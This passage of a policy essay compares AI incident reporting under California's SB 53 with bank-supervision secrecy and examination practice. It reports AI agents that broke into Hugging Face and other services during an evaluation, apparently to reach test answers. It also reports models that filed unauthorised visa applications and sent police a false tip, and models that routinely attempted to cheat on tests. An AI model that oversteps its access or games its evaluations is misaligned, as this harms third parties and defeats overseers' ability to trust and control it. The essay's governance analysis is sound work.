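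They regard increased catastrophic risk as the hardest condition to meet, because the incident did limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that models with today's capabilities could cause loss-of-control incidents, so it would have some difficulty arguing that the incident revealed no material increase in the risk. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the case for requiring a report was stronger after 26 August than at the hearing.

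If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, any 15-day deadline for reporting it would have expired on 4 August, three weeks before the company published the evidence of tampering. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes the duty to report depend on whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, which is what officials want incident reports to help them find out.

Snow could offer an opinion because the incident was already public. When an incident stays private, the company classifies it, and if the company decides not to report it, the state receives no information it could use to check that decision. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Officials might also learn of such an incident from the quarterly internal-use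 summary, but that document covers a company's risk assessments and need not list what went wrong during testing.

The problem extends beyond one incident and one state. *Deviant Machines* looks at a range of cases and finds that nearly all appear to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the legal question to others. New York and Illinois have copied the definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have produced a report either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the internal-only model that carried out most of the attack. The federal definition of a control incident, published in October, would easily cover the attack, but following it is voluntary.

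Banks have used the same kind of gap, as with the "uncommitted" credit lines that Tarullo describes.

### Whom OpenAI told anyway

OpenAI told many people without waiting for a law to require it. It notified Hugging Face and told the software company JFrog about flaws the agents had found in JFrog's product. The agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other evaluations. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was contacting the owners of those services. It had the security firm CrowdStrike help check its findings, and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved.

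A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED's account of the remark doesn't name the authorities or give any dates, so the public knows more about what OpenAI told a software supplier than about what it told the government.

Even so, this was far more than SB 53 would have required. OpenAI's first public post, on 21 July, could have supplied most of the information needed for the state's short form. In it, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the 19 July alert, but did not mention the warnings in May and June. OpenAI may not yet have connected them. A state official who received a similar report would have had no particular reason to ask about those warnings.

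OpenAI's disclosure doesn't show that companies can be relied on to volunteer such information. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server among the evidence, so OpenAI would probably have had to explain itself before long. A company may not come forward when nobody is looking for the culprit. For example, Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

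Openness can also expose a company to legal action. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and in November California's attorney general sued it, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the hack, as reported in LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). These actions may be justified, but Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

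### Three kinds of delay

Anthropic's disclosures in October 2026 show how much delays can differ. The company disclosed the 20 visa applications that one of its models filed on a live State Department website, and a false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

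In both cases, most of that time passed before the company detected the problem. Anthropic then took perhaps a week or two to notify the police. At OpenAI, the alert that led to the discovery of the first break-in came eight days after it, and the company contacted Hugging Face within a day or so of the alert.

The legal deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days limit only the time between discovery and notice. The required notice also goes to a state agency, so it would not have gone to the Philadelphia police, who had received a false tip.

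The visa applications raise a slightly different worry, because the model filed them in both May and August. Either Anthropic had not noticed the first ones by August, or it had noticed and failed to prevent more. If Anthropic had told the State Department in May, somebody might have checked whether the problem had stopped.

The last delay is between notifying the people affected and telling everyone else. Once OpenAI knew it was responsible, it took a day to tell the public. For the visa applications, about five months passed between the first filing and publication. A longer delay isn't always bad, since a company may need time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it. But the developer generally decides how long to wait, because no law in force requires it to make such incidents public.

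### How low to set the threshold

OpenAI opposed SB 53 when it was a bill. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked California to strengthen the law after the attack. It is harder to say how much more developers should have to report.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that most official definitions of an incident, including the EU's, require that harm has occurred, while broader ones include events that could have caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that counts near misses as incidents. According to Hoefer's summary, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

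The usual argument for collecting near misses is that they are more common than accidents and can reveal the same weaknesses. Hoefer argues that a collection of near misses can identify what keeps almost failing, while an accident identifies something that failed once. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends a good deal on luck. If OpenAI's agents had believed that a hospital was storing the answers to their test, they might have disrupted its servers and injured patients. OpenAI's own failures would have been the same, but only then would it clearly have had to report them.

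A duty to report near misses might also help before any official reads the report. In May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, and in July the people handling a related problem didn't understand what that meant. If the law had required OpenAI to write up the May episode for the state, the company might have connected the two sooner. This would only work if the team recognised the episode as a near miss, which is far from certain.

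The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues for narrower reporting duties. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* recommends mandatory reports only for events that meet specific thresholds, and voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings. The Forum argues that broad rules would overwhelm officials with unimportant reports, and that vague rules would lead companies to report different things. It also worries that companies will share less with one another if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

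These concerns are reasonable, even though the companies raising them would have to do the reporting. But so far the Forum's members have shared information voluntarily only among themselves. They signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum credits it with concrete security improvements. On sharing with governments, the Forum says only that it is exploring suitable ways to do so. A company could therefore tell five competitors about a near miss under this agreement without any government official learning of it.

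Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a compromise that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, while keeping reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. Under this compromise, reporting the attack on Hugging Face would have been voluntary unless Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure.

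Over-reporting would be a bigger burden for the officials who have to sort through the reports than for developers. Writing a report as short as California's takes little work compared with investigating the event, which developers ought to do anyway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research finding that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a visible response or correction. That could mean that most reports are unimportant, or that the people receiving them lack the power or staff to act. Either way, more reports alone won't help much.

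With only a handful of frontier developers, an office could handle quite a few reports from each, but not a report every time a model misbehaves. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI reviewed millions of model runs after the attack. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, the few that mattered would be very hard to find.

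One way around this is to ask for individual reports when an agent gets past a control or reaches an outside system, and for regular totals of the attempts that safeguards stopped. *Deviant Machines* recommends counting contained cases as well as failures, and Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports that combine many events. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends standard categories in place of long narratives, which would make reports easier to compare but could leave out the occasional detail that turns out to matter. Under this arrangement, the unauthorised internet access in May would have needed its own report, while thousands of failed attempts to cheat would have been reported only as a total.

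Regulators will set the reporting threshold in the wrong place at first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident more than four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Still, too many reports are easier to recover from than too few, because an office that receives too many can see the problem and raise the threshold, while one that receives too few may think that everything is fine. That is a good reason to start with a fairly low threshold and let officials adjust it, as Arnold and Llerena propose, provided that somebody has time to read the reports.

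A lower threshold may also make companies more guarded about what they write. A candid account of what failed and what engineers knew would help prevent the next incident, but Hoefer observes that it could be just as useful to someone suing the company. European aviation rules address a similar problem by protecting people who file mandatory or voluntary reports and by removing identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as evidence that governments can require reports without punishing the people who make them. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pilot who admits a mistake needs protection from an employer or a regulator, while an AI developer is itself the employer and may have decided to take the risk. Removing names also wouldn't hide much when only a few companies could have written the report.

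## Who may see the information, and the case for keeping it secret

American bank supervisors have long defended their secrecy by arguing that it keeps banks candid. Their rules are much stricter than those in the new AI laws, and generally stop a bank from telling even its shareholders what examiners found. In 2026, two of the three federal banking agencies proposed loosening the rules, and one of them conceded that the current rules make it harder to hold supervisors accountable.

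### What counts as secret

Each agency has its own rules. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, define confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in its supervision, investigations or enforcement, plus anything derived from or related to it. CSI includes examination reports, letters to the bank, and any part of another document that would reveal their contents, which could include a director's own notes of a meeting with examiners.

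A bank's ordinary business records don't become secret just because an examiner has read them. In a proposal to rewrite its rules, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), gives the example of a business plan. The copy the bank gives its examiners would be CSI, but the copy on the bank's computers probably would not, so the bank could show that copy to anyone.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but Exemption 8 lets agencies withhold anything "contained in or related to" the reports that bank supervisors prepare or use. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the exemption covers the entire examination process and makes no exception for people with a good reason to see the records.

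Exemption 8 only allows the agencies to refuse requests. The agencies' own regulations, which treat CSI as government property, ban banks from disclosing it. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows*, trace the claim of ownership back to at least 1943. All three agencies put it in their rules in 1967 without explaining it, and in 1974 the OCC added a warning that unauthorised disclosure might be a crime. The secrecy is older still, since examiners did not show their reports even to the banks until 1916, and then only in summary.

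### What a court can see

Federal judges developed the *bank examination privilege* to settle what information someone who sues a bank can obtain, a question Exemption 8 doesn't answer. The leading account is Ginsburg (1992), in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency*, an opinion of the federal appeals court in Washington.

Shareholders accused Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company, of hiding how badly a slump in New England property had damaged its loans. When they asked for its examination reports, the company refused because bank regulators' rules forbade it to share them, so the shareholders subpoenaed the regulators. The trial judge remarked that "Everybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders," and ordered the regulators to hand over whatever they had already given the bank.

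The appeals court thought this reasoning would destroy the privilege, because examiners always give a bank their report so that it can respond. It told the trial judge to reconsider, but upheld an order to release the factual parts of the examiners' interview notes, because the privilege protects only opinions and recommendations. A judge can release even those for a good enough reason. The judge must first consider how relevant they are, whether other evidence exists, how serious the case is, the government's role in it, and whether officials will become timid if courts can expose what they write.

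The privilege is less dependable than it looks, because Congress never put it in a statute and federal courts have declined to apply it in lawsuits that rest on state law. In one such case, a Kentucky court ruled that FDIC and Federal Reserve examination records had no protection, but it vacated the ruling after the parties settled. By contrast, a federal statute protects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, even in state-law cases.

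SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but that exemption is not a privilege in court. A developer that reports an incident to California can be fairly confident that the state won't give the report to a journalist, but it should be less confident that it can keep the report from someone suing the company.

### Following one finding

Suppose a Federal Reserve examiner discovers that a bank could not restore its payment systems quickly after a cyberattack. The examiner sends the bank a supervisory finding, and the bank's managers and directors have to work out how to fix the problem. The Federal Reserve's rules, and accounts by people who want to change them, show who else can learn about the problem.

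| Who | Can they learn of the finding? |
|---|---|
| Directors, officers and employees of the bank and its affiliates | Yes, when the bank's business requires it |
| The bank's lawyers and auditors | Yes, for their work for the bank |
| Consultants and technology suppliers | Yes, if they need it for their work and agree in writing to keep it secret |
| Other bank supervisors | Yes, from the Federal Reserve, or from the bank if its Federal Reserve contact agrees |
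| Other government agencies, including the police | Usually only if the Federal Reserve's general counsel approves a written request |
| The Treasury secretary | Not from the bank, unless the agencies make a special arrangement |
| Members of Congress | Not from the bank, unless the general counsel gives permission |
| Shareholders, depositors and possible merger partners | Only if they convince the general counsel that they have a substantial need |
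| Someone suing the bank | By the same route, and then perhaps through a court |
| Journalists and the public | No |

Under the rules, a bank employee who receives a subpoena for CSI must appear and "respectfully decline" to answer. If the court then orders the employee to answer, the employee must keep declining and tell the Federal Reserve, unless a federal court has given the Federal Reserve a chance to object.

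A bank can use its own records to tell investors that its payment systems would be slow to recover, but it can't tell them that an examiner found this unacceptable or has asked three times for a repair. A sound bank can't advertise its rating either. This restriction makes some sense, because if good banks could advertise their ratings, everyone would draw conclusions about the banks that didn't.

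### Whose secret is it?

Who can give up a secret is one sign of whom it protects. A company can publish its own trade secrets, but a bank can't publish its examination report. Although banks benefit from that secrecy, the law gives the agency control of it. Only the agency can waive the examination privilege, and if it chooses not to assert the privilege in a lawsuit, the bank can't assert it instead.

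Gannon, Steele and Tahyar think this secrecy mostly protects supervisory staff. Two are lawyers who work with banks and the third is a former Treasury official, and they say they usually disagree about policy. They complain that bank supervisors "almost never have to show their work". Some critics think supervisors are too close to the banks, while others think they pursue political goals of their own. Because the files are secret, outsiders have little evidence to settle the argument.

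Senator Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, holds the second view. In a June letter to the banking agencies, Hagerty (2026) described how the FDIC had privately told banks to "pause" or refrain from offering services connected with digital assets. The letters were CSI, so banks could not publish them and had little opportunity to challenge them or alert Congress. Many banks gave up or suspended the business. Someone who thinks the FDIC was right to be wary of cryptocurrency could still object to the method, because the regulator discouraged a lawful activity across an industry through a policy that legislators had not seen and so could not debate.

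The letter also describes a case from 2022, when the president of a regional Federal Reserve Bank cited CSI as a reason for not telling Senator Pat Toomey why a firm had lost its account at the central bank. According to Toomey's staff, the president had previously acknowledged that the information was not CSI. Courts are more sceptical of officials who use secrecy to protect themselves. In a ruling reproduced by FindLaw, the appeals court that decided the Fleet case held that agencies should not use the closely related privilege for internal deliberations when the government's own intent is the central issue in a lawsuit.

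SB 53 leaves developers in control of their own reports and doesn't appear to stop them from complaining publicly about how officials respond. California would therefore find it hard to change an industry's behaviour through letters nobody could mention, as the FDIC did.

The drawback is that a company chooses what to reveal. A developer can tell a newspaper if officials make an unreasonable demand, but it has no reason to tell anyone if officials read an alarming report and do nothing. As a result, the AI rules mostly hide lenient supervision, while the banking rules hide both lenient and harsh supervision.

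### The 2026 proposals

Hagerty accepted that confidentiality helps banks and supervisors speak frankly, but asked the agencies to let banks share CSI, in confidence, with the Treasury secretary and members of Congress. In the letter, he also asked them to consider letting banks share CSI with lawyers, consultants, possible merger partners and one another.

A week later, the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) proposed the agency's first significant revision of its disclosure rules in about 30 years. A bank would no longer need permission to share confidential information for a business purpose with its lawyers, its majority shareholder, certain suppliers and some possible merger partners, if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

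The OCC's proposal followed in August. It would let a bank share CSI without permission in six situations:

- with an affiliate, such as its parent company;
- with an American supplier or consultant that needs the information;
- with a candidate for a senior executive job, one candidate at a time;
- with up to three possible merger partners;
- with those partners' American lawyers and consultants;
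- with a non-profit organisation that combines anonymised information from many banks, either to publish the results or, if it is a trade association, to lobby for its members.

The OCC's proposal would also drop its warning about criminal penalties, but the FDIC's would not, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). The warning had been legally weak since 2020, when the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as government property under the federal fraud laws. Gannon and colleagues note that prosecutors then moved to drop a case against an FDIC employee who had taken copies of banks' plans for their own failure. A trial judge had already found that the agency lost only the thumb drives. Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October.

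The OCC acknowledges that the present rules hinder government accountability "by limiting the public's access" to information about how it supervises banks. Yet nearly everyone on its list of permitted recipients has business with the bank. None of the six situations would let a bank share the information with a member of Congress, which was Hagerty's first request. The exception for non-profits would do the most for public access, since a university could use it to publish research on what examiners are finding. But each bank would decide whether to take part, and banks with a grievance against their examiners might be the most willing. Trade associations would get new material for their lobbying, while anyone who suspected that examiners were too lenient would depend on leniently treated banks to volunteer the evidence.

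Both agencies would also generally stop withholding records after 25 years. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved have left, the criticisms no longer apply, and competitors can learn nothing useful. Much of this would be true of a frontier AI model within a few years or sooner. A state that accepted the OCC's reasoning could keep most AI reports secret for two or three years instead of 25, with exceptions for material that stays dangerous.

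### Does secrecy make companies candid?

Ginsburg's opinion contains the classic argument that secrecy protects candour. Bank supervision is a long, informal conversation between regulators and banks that covers everything from loans to the quality of the managers, and it rarely ends in a formal order. In 1991 the OCC supervised about 3,800 national banks and issued 83 cease-and-desist orders. Otherwise it relied on criticism and response, and Ginsburg reasoned that both sides would be less frank without the privilege.

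This is plausible, but Ginsburg presents it as common sense and cites no evidence of how much franker people are in private. It is also more convincing for a manager's private doubts about a new line of business than for the loan files, which examiners can see anyway. Examiners' candour matters too, since an examiner who thinks a chief risk officer is incompetent will probably say so more gently if the officer's lawyer is going to read it.

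Officials who oversee AI depend more on companies' candour because they have few ways of finding things out for themselves. But keeping a report from the public doesn't remove a company's fear of the people who read it. If a developer is worried that California's attorney general will sue, keeping the evidence from journalists does little to reassure it.

Aviation has dealt with this problem by changing who receives the report. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes accidentally flying into restricted airspace over California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and an order to stay out sounded like permission to enter. Nothing bad happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day, so Accascina reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

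NASA, which runs the system, has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in what they report. It protected Accascina's identity, and prompt reporting brought limited immunity from penalties for an inadvertent violation. These protections give pilots good reason to use the system. Individual reports stay confidential, but NASA publishes what it learns in a database and in bulletins that any pilot can read. The article is one satisfied pilot's account and gives no figures on how many accidents the system has prevented.

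It's harder to see why an AI company would report. There are too few frontier developers for anonymity to work, and immunity may also be worth less to a developer than to a pilot. A reader who commented on the article pointed out that air traffic controllers and military radar operators can see a plane without anyone reporting it. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace may already have been seen, and so has good reason to want immunity. But a developer whose agent misbehaves inside its own laboratory may be the only witness, so it might decide that silence is safer than any immunity the government could offer.

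Immunity can encourage voluntary reports, but when a developer already has to report an incident, immunity rewards it for obeying the law. It would be better to offer protection only for information that SB 53 doesn't require, such as a frank analysis of why the safeguards failed. Officials would still have to decide whether "inadvertent" covers a company that saw a warning and carried on testing.

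The aviation model seems to suit engineers better than their employers. Frontier developers employ many engineers, so removing a name from a report might hide who sent it, although the company would still be obvious. Like pilots, engineers notice small failures first and have reason to worry about speaking up. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw agents reach the internet in May 2026 could have sent a short account to an outside body. SB 53's whistleblower provisions offer employees some protection, but reports under the law go to the state, not to a body that only studies safety.

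The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a system that borrows some of this model. The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would let companies that build and use AI share information about failures, mainly security failures. Accascina likes the idea but objects that participating organisations would run it and governments would only observe, so it would have no equivalent of NASA. The article suggests keeping reports confidential and making the lessons public by default, and argues that the company involved should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish. The same rule would be sensible for the state offices.

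### Runs and trade secrets

The OCC warns that careless disclosure could drive away a bank's customers and investors and might lead to a run. It gives no figures, but the mechanism is credible. If depositors hear that examiners are worried, they may withdraw their money, and the withdrawals may cause a bank that could have recovered to fail.

This argument hardly applies to AI developers, because customers who abandon a model don't make it more dangerous. The company may lose a great deal of money, but that is a normal result of selling a product people don't trust. Bad publicity for an AI company mostly hurts the company itself, while bad publicity for a bank can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the bank's mistakes. The prospect of bad publicity may also encourage AI developers to be careful.

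Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for secrecy. If a government leaked how a developer trained its latest model, rivals could use the information and the developer would lose something valuable. But this protection doesn't require an exemption as broad as exemption 8, because the Freedom of Information Act has a separate one, exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. To get exemption 4 protection from the Federal Reserve, a company has to mark the confidential parts of its submission, explain in reasonable detail why they qualify, and keep them separate from everything else. The protection generally lapses after ten years unless the company justifies a longer period.

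Those requirements would fit AI reports well. A developer could mark the paragraphs that describe its training method as confidential, and the state could release the rest unless there was another reason to withhold it. Most incident reports wouldn't need those paragraphs, because officials can learn that an agent broke into another company's server without learning what data the developer trained it on.

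### Lawsuits and safe harbours

A company's lawyers will worry more about giving evidence to someone who wants to sue than about revealing trade secrets. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They propose *safe harbours*, legal provisions that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

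A safe harbour could mean at least two things. It could stop people from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving them free to prove the same facts in other ways. Or it could excuse the company from liability for the incident it reported. The second would be much more generous to the company, at the victims' expense. If OpenAI could have escaped liability for the attack on Hugging Face by reporting it to California, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses.

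Banking law has a modest version of the first kind. Under a federal statute, a bank can show its examiners a confidential email from its lawyer without losing the right to withhold that email in a later lawsuit. The statute protects only information that the bank could already have withheld.

A court could apply Ginsburg's distinction between facts and opinions to AI by letting people who sue a developer see its logs and the record of what its agents did, but not the analysis the company wrote for officials about why its safeguards failed. The company would keep some incentive to be honest about its mistakes, and victims would still have their evidence. Facts and opinions would not always be easy to separate, because an engineer explaining what went wrong will often put both in the same sentence, such as "The monitor was switched off and we should have noticed."

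### Details that would help attackers

The security argument for secrecy is stronger for AI than for most banking information. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws, and publishing them before anyone had repaired them would have been reckless. It would also be reckless to publish a working method of getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen. In these cases, secrecy protects the public more than it protects the company or the agency.

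Confidential reporting works only if the government can keep a secret, and in July 2026 the banking agencies had to reassure banks on this point. Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reported that the agencies said they would limit how much highly sensitive examination material they collect and store, for example by reading it on the bank's premises. They also promised to tell a bank within 72 hours if someone compromised its data. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, contrasted this with the banks' own duty to report a serious breach within 36 hours. Unlike the banks' deadline, which is in a binding rule, the agencies' deadline is in a memo that nobody can enforce.

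Reading documents on the premises would suit AI developers too. The full risk assessment behind an internal-use summary might contain details that a state emergency office does not want to keep on its servers. An official could read it at the company and take away only their own conclusions. But the official would then have no copy to show what the company disclosed, so someone would at least need to record which version the official read.

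Dangerous details also tend to be a small part of a report, and many of them eventually stop being dangerous. Once a software company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the update, there is much less reason to hide how the flaw worked, but instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. A single rule for the whole document would therefore keep some details secret too long or release others too soon.

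### Sending different parts to different people

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest dividing the information instead. Descriptions of how a company builds its models, what it plans to train next and how people use its products would go only to governments. Information about safety tests, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join and stop those that don't contribute from benefiting.

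Other developers and experts might receive reports without the company's name, but governments with good enough security would always get it. A company could also send evidence of a dangerous capability to some agencies and not others. To discourage companies from dropping out of a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that each could pay a deposit and get it back gradually by participating in good faith. For a compulsory scheme, they suggest combining safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and giving officials the resources to understand the reports.

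This is usefully more open than SB 53. If one developer's agents find a way around a common safeguard, its competitors are probably the people who most need to know, and California has no duty to tell them. But the scheme protects commercial secrets more closely than dangerous information. Details of a company's training data would go only to governments, while evidence that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would also go to rival companies and outside experts. The reason Kolt and colleagues give is that rivals need to check whether their own models can do the same thing. Every company and expert in the scheme would therefore need excellent security. Kolt and colleagues also admit that the categories overlap, because a technique for making a model safer can reveal how the company made it more capable.

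Their proposal leaves out the public, who could be told some of what developers report. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to report the unauthorised internet access in May 2026. The route the agents used would have had to stay secret until OpenAI closed it. The engineers' explanation of how it happened would have deserved some protection from lawsuits, and other developers would have learned a lot from it. Disclosing only that the company's agents had got past a restriction would have embarrassed OpenAI, but once the route was closed, it would not have helped attackers or revealed trade secrets.

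The case for keeping officials' responses secret is weaker still. Examiners have a fair argument that they write more bluntly in private, and the same would be true of officials who deal with AI companies. But officials could publish the date a report arrived, whether the state asked for changes, and when the company made them, without quoting either side.

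## Whether officials can test what they are told

An official at California's Office of Emergency Services who receives a developer's quarterly risk summary can compare it with the last one and ask the company questions. But SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to show the official its logs or let the official talk to the engineers who ran the tests. A bank examiner, by contrast, can check a bank's claim that its loans are sound by reading the loan files.

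### How a bank examination works

Examiners must have access to all of a bank's records and employees, according to the FDIC's *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), a chapter of its examiners' manual. If a bank withholds information, the examiner tells a regional office, which decides how to get it. Banks that the FDIC supervises normally have a full on-site examination every year, but healthy ones with less than $3 billion in assets may go 18 months between examinations.

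Preparation for a bank examination starts at least three months ahead, according to the FDIC's *Examination Planning* (2023). A supervisor contacts the bank and sends a questionnaire about what has changed since the last examination. The examiner in charge reads the previous reports, talks to the bank's outside auditor and drafts a plan. The bank then receives a *request list* of documents to supply, which the examiner tailors to its business. A bank that has recently started lending to property developers can expect to supply a lot of information about those loans.

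Reviewing loans usually takes the most work in a bank examination. The examiners choose a sample themselves and read the files to judge the quality of each loan and whether the bank followed the law and its own policies. They can do this from their own offices if the files are electronic, and they can read board minutes and audit reports there too. They visit the bank to question managers, verify financial information and watch how its controls work in practice.

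Bank examiners don't check everything. The FDIC lets them test fewer transactions at a bank that manages risk well, and once they have tested its systems, they can often rely on its internal reports. So they too take a lot on trust, but only after looking at evidence that the bank didn't pick. That check is worth making because banks systematically rate their own loans too generously, and examination reduces the inflation, according to regulators' data on large loans.

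Examiners can also recalculate a bank's figures. Suppose a bank reports $9 billion of capital against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 9%, when the required minimum is 8%. After reviewing loan files, the examiners conclude that borrowers will never repay $2 billion of the bank's loans, and the bank has set nothing aside for the loss. Its capital falls to $7 billion and its risk-weighted assets to $98 billion, which lowers the ratio to about 7.1% and puts the bank below the minimum.

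Near the end of an examination, the examiner in charge discusses provisional CAMELS ratings with senior managers and, where appropriate, the board. Examiners give special consideration to the quality of management when they set the overall rating, which isn't an average of the six components. A regional director or a deputy must approve the ratings before the bank receives its final report. If the overall rating has dropped to 3 or worse, the chief executive gets a letter, usually at the closing meeting. Under the letter, the bank must stabilise itself and get the regional director's agreement before any transaction that would greatly change its balance sheet.

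Larger and riskier banks undergo *continuous* examination instead. A designated examiner, often with a dedicated team, carries out targeted reviews over the year and sends the board a letter after each. Between reviews, the team monitors the bank's finances and talks to its managers, so it doesn't have to relearn the business each time.

### What examiners learn that outsiders don't

The three federal agencies were spending nearly $4 billion a year on bank supervision around 2020. This work would be wasteful if examiners only found what anyone could work out from public accounts. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings to test whether examiners learn more than that.

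The researchers studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks, from 2005 to 2023. The Federal Reserve rated these companies from 1 to 5 on a scale similar to CAMELS. The researchers built a statistical model to predict each rating from the company's previous rating, its financial accounts and market data if its shares were publicly traded. They rounded the prediction to a whole number and compared it with the rating the examiner gave.

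The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The average gap between the real rating and the prediction was 0.219 of a grade, so roughly four ratings in five matched. If examiners learn important things in private, the gap should be wider when they have better access to the bank. It was:

- The gap was 0.027 of a grade larger when the examination took place on site.
- It was 0.033 smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank than when it was within 25.
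- It was 0.042 smaller at companies with publicly traded shares, about which outsiders already know a lot. On-site work also made less difference at those companies.

These effects are small, since an extra 0.027 of a grade means that about three more ratings in every 100 differ from the prediction by one grade. When the researchers compared different examiners at the same bank, the effect of distance persisted but the effect of on-site work weakened, perhaps because few banks switched between the two kinds of examination.

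The study may understate what examiners learn, because it counts anything reflected in the previous rating as already known. That rating is secret too, and may include what an examiner discovered two years ago. Ratings are also crude, so an examiner who finds a weakness in a bank's computer systems may demand a repair without changing the rating. Rimmy Tomy, an accounting researcher at the University of Chicago, noted in comments on the research that ratings don't capture supervisors' behind-the-scenes work.

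Tomy's main criticism is that the gap mixes private information with personal judgement, random error and anything missing from the model. Tomy suggested estimating everything in a single step, and the May 2026 version includes such a test, with similar results. But a different statistical method can't show that an examiner who disagreed with the model was right.

The banks' later results only partly show whether the examiners were right. A rating one grade tougher than predicted led to a 5.9% fall in assets and a modest rise in capital, but a bank would probably respond the same way to a mistaken bad rating. Bad loans were about 0.1 percentage points higher after unexpectedly lenient ratings, compared with an average of 1.3%. We would expect fewer bad loans if the examiners had been lenient because they had learned something reassuring. Some of them were probably wrong, or their leniency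 encouraged the banks to take more risk.

Ratings also depend partly on how harsh the examiner is. An examiner who rated other banks a full grade more harshly than the model predicted would rate the next one about a quarter of a grade more harshly. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) also found that the examiner's identity partly predicted ratings, even when banks were in the same condition. Leniency also changes over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that ratings were most generous, compared with the prediction, during the financial crisis that began in 2007, and harshest in 2014.

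The evidence suggests that examiners learn things that public data don't reveal, but it is weaker on how often they interpret that information correctly. Outsiders can't easily rerun the analysis, because the ratings are confidential and all four researchers work for the Federal Reserve. The finding most relevant to AI is that access matters more at companies the public knows little about. A developer running an unreleased model inside its own offices is an extreme case.

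### What AI officials can ask for

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the main AI authorities. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses.

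The AI Office can evaluate a model only when the company's documents leave it unclear whether the company is complying, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk. Regulators examine banks every year or so, even if nobody suspects a problem. The difference matters most when a company hasn't noticed its own problem, because its documents then give officials no reason to suspect one.

CAISI's testing agreements with American developers are voluntary, and the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, also relies on companies' cooperation. Unlike bank examiners, neither can compel a company to cooperate.

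| | Documents | Staff | Direct testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal bank examiners** | Any record of the bank | Any employee | Any loan or other transaction |
| **EU AI Office** | Can demand them | No general right to question employees in the Act's rules for these models | Can evaluate a model for specified reasons |
| **CAISI (US)** | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
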